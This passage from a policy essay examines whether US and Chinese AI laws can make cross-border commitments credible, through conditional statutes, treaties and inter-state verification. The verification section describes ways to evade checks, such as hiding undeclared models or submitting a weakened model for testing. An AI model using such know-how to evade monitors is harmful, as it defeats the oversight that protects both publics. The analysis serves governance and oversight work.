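In the CBS interview, Trump rejected regulations that would leave the United States in "a deep second position" behind China, according to The Indian Express' *US President Donald Trump says AI risks can be managed*. After the Shenzhen summit he favoured reasonable rules, but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value", as Frudd reports. Officials in Beijing could reasonably conclude that he would tolerate limits on American companies only while those companies were ahead. If both countries took this position, at most one would accept limits at any time, because they can't both be ahead.

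This is a serious objection, but it treats each state as a single actor. On 16 November California's Attorney General sued OpenAI. Three days later Trump told leaders in Shenzhen that the United States would allow nothing to "control and stifle" AI, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'* (2026), but he could not call off the lawsuit. Freeing OpenAI from all legal restraint would also mean dealing with New York, Illinois and the European Commission. In China one regulator helps write the standards and applies them, so relaxing them would meet fewer obstacles.

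States may also enforce a rule against their own companies out of self-interest. A rival can therefore more easily believe a state's promise about loss of control, which could also harm that state, than one about models that could break into the rival's systems.

The objection also applies to most international agreements, and some of them have worked. No court could have stopped the Soviet Union or the United States from resuming nuclear tests in the atmosphere after the 1963 test ban treaty. Each could tolerate leaving the other to enforce the ban on itself because it could detect the other's explosions and resume its own tests in response.

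At present, foreign governments can rarely do either with AI companies. For the Beijing officials in the earlier example, the objection outweighs the case for legal force. American law may persuade them to exchange testing methods or warnings, since they would lose little if the Americans proved unreliable, but it shouldn't persuade them to leave Chinese companies behind for a year.

### Laws that depend on each other

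A country can risk less by making its own law conditional on another country's. American copyright law once did this. From 1891, it protected foreign authors only if the president had proclaimed that their country gave Americans similar rights. Authors could easily tell whether a foreign country was protecting their rights, because pirated books were sold openly.

A Chinese AI statute could require developers to hold back models above a certain hacking ability for as long as American law required the same and American companies complied. The United States would pass a matching law. If either country discovered a breach in the other, it could release its own developers from the requirement.

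The arithmetic for the officials in Beijing shows when this would help. In the earlier example they put the chance that the American company would hold back at 0.64 and needed 0.8, because misplaced trust would cost China four times what mutual restraint would gain it. Suppose that this loss builds up evenly over a year. If the officials discover the breach after three months and release their own developers, China loses only a quarter as much, which equals the gain. Let d be the chance that they discover it that soon, and assume that otherwise China suffers the full loss. The expected loss is then 4 − 3d times the gain, and the probability they need is

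(4 − 3d) / (5 − 3d)

This is still 0.8 if there is no chance of early discovery, and it falls to 0.5 if early discovery is certain. It reaches 0.64 when d is about 0.74, so the conditional law would make reliance reasonable only if the officials had roughly a three-in-four chance of catching a breach within three months. An audit report published a year after the release would not help.

The calculation fails if the damage comes all at once, as it could if a company published the weights of a dangerous model. Conditional laws therefore work better for promises about gradual advantages, such as a head start in selling a product, than for promises about a single irreversible act.

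They can also collapse over a false alarm. A suspicious official might misread an ordinary product update as a breach, or a company that wanted to escape the rules might encourage the suspicion. The laws could reduce this danger by requiring the two sides to consult for a set period before either reacted, but this would delay the response to a real breach.

In the United States, Congress would have to write any law whose force depended on whether another country was enforcing its AI rules. In *Zschernig v. Miller* (1968), the Supreme Court ruled against an Oregon law that let people abroad inherit property only if their countries gave Americans similar rights. Oregon's judges had been assessing foreign governments to apply the law, which the Court considered an intrusion into federal foreign policy. A California law that depended on China's enforcement of its AI rules would be open to the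 same objection.

### A treaty with laws to carry it out

A country that passes a conditional law can still repeal it at any time. Under a treaty, repeal would break a promise to another state. The treaty could cover governments as well as their companies.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, requires each member to forbid people on its territory from making chemical weapons and to make it a crime. Congress passed the American law in 1998. An AI treaty could similarly require each country to make developers meet an agreed threshold, report escapes and keep test records. The domestic laws would bind the companies, and the treaty would entitle other members to complain if a country failed to pass or enforce those laws.

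Passing the laws matters because a treaty doesn't automatically give American courts a rule they can apply to a company. This is partly why Texas could ignore the international judgment in *Medellín v. Texas*. Congress can also pass a statute that conflicts with an earlier treaty, and American courts will follow the statute even though the country is then in breach of its promise to the other members.

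The chemical weapons law also lets the president refuse an international inspection of an American facility if the inspection may threaten national security. A similar clause would be hard to keep out of an AI law, and a rival would expect the president to use it to block inspections of the most sensitive laboratories.

The politics are unfavourable to a treaty for now. Trump opposes what he calls globalist regulation, and a treaty would need the votes of two thirds of the senators present. Xi has been more supportive in public. According to SITA, he said in the summer that AI must always remain under human control, and he supported laws, monitoring and systems for early warning and emergency response, though this does not mean he would accept foreign inspectors. A smaller executive agreement seems more plausible, because Trump said after the Shenzhen meeting that he and Xi would work together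 on "reasonable regulations". The two expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami. The next president could drop such an agreement much more easily than Congress could repeal a statute.

### What verification between states would have to establish

Countries that sign a treaty or pass matching laws need some way to check that the other is complying. A rival government could learn only part of what it would want to know from domestic enforcement.

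| Subject | Domestic enforcement | Verification between states |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Officials start with the developers and models they know about | Inspectors must also have a good chance of finding large models that nobody declared |
| Possible offender | A company | A company, its government, or both together |
| Evidence | Mostly company records, which officials can demand | Evidence that the inspected country cannot easily fake or withhold |
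| Standard | Enough to persuade a judge or regulator at home | Enough to persuade a suspicious rival |
| Timing | A penalty can follow years later | The warning must come while the other side can still respond |
| Secrets | Home officials may see confidential material | The check must not give a rival the model or military information |

The biggest gap is that compliance with these laws doesn't rule out unreported models. California can show that OpenAI followed its framework for every model it reported, but the Chinese government would also want to know whether anyone had trained a more dangerous model in secret, perhaps for the American military. The US government would want to know the same about a Chinese laboratory. Inspectors might start with hardware, since training a frontier model takes many advanced chips and a lot of electricity. They could compare chip sales with the chips they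 count in declared data centres, and look for undeclared sites by their construction, cooling and power supply. These methods would be less likely to detect a secret project that used fewer chips or spread them over many buildings.

Even after finding a data centre, inspectors would need some way to tell what its chips were doing, because the same chips can train a model to hack or to predict the weather. One option is to attach monitoring devices that record enough about the computation to check a declared training run without copying the model's weights. Both countries would have to trust the devices, but American and Chinese engineers would each worry that equipment made by the other side might leak secrets. The two sides might therefore need to design and build the devices together, which would take time.

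Inspectors would also need to confirm that the model a company tested is the one it uses. A developer could submit a weakened version for testing and keep the stronger one for its own staff or its government. Comparing cryptographic fingerprints of the weights could show whether the two models are identical, but only if inspectors could check the file running in the data centre.

Staff could report what technical monitoring misses, but SB 53's whistleblower protection doesn't cover reports to foreign inspectors. An engineer who told a Chinese inspector about a hidden model could lose her job and might face prosecution for disclosing secrets. A verification agreement would have to create a safe way to report to an international body, and both governments would have to change their laws to protect people who used it.

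Domestic laws could still provide much of the information that international inspectors would use. The inspectors could compare companies' unredacted documents, New York's register and China's registration files with what they found in the data centres.

Some promises are much easier to check. Anyone can see whether a company has published a model's weights, so Chinese and American developers could delay such releases and each government could check the other side's compliance online. When Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 in August, people abroad could see that the files weren't available, but not who was using the model inside the company or among its vetted partners. A first agreement between rivals would probably have to cover public releases and leave internal use until the two countries can check it.
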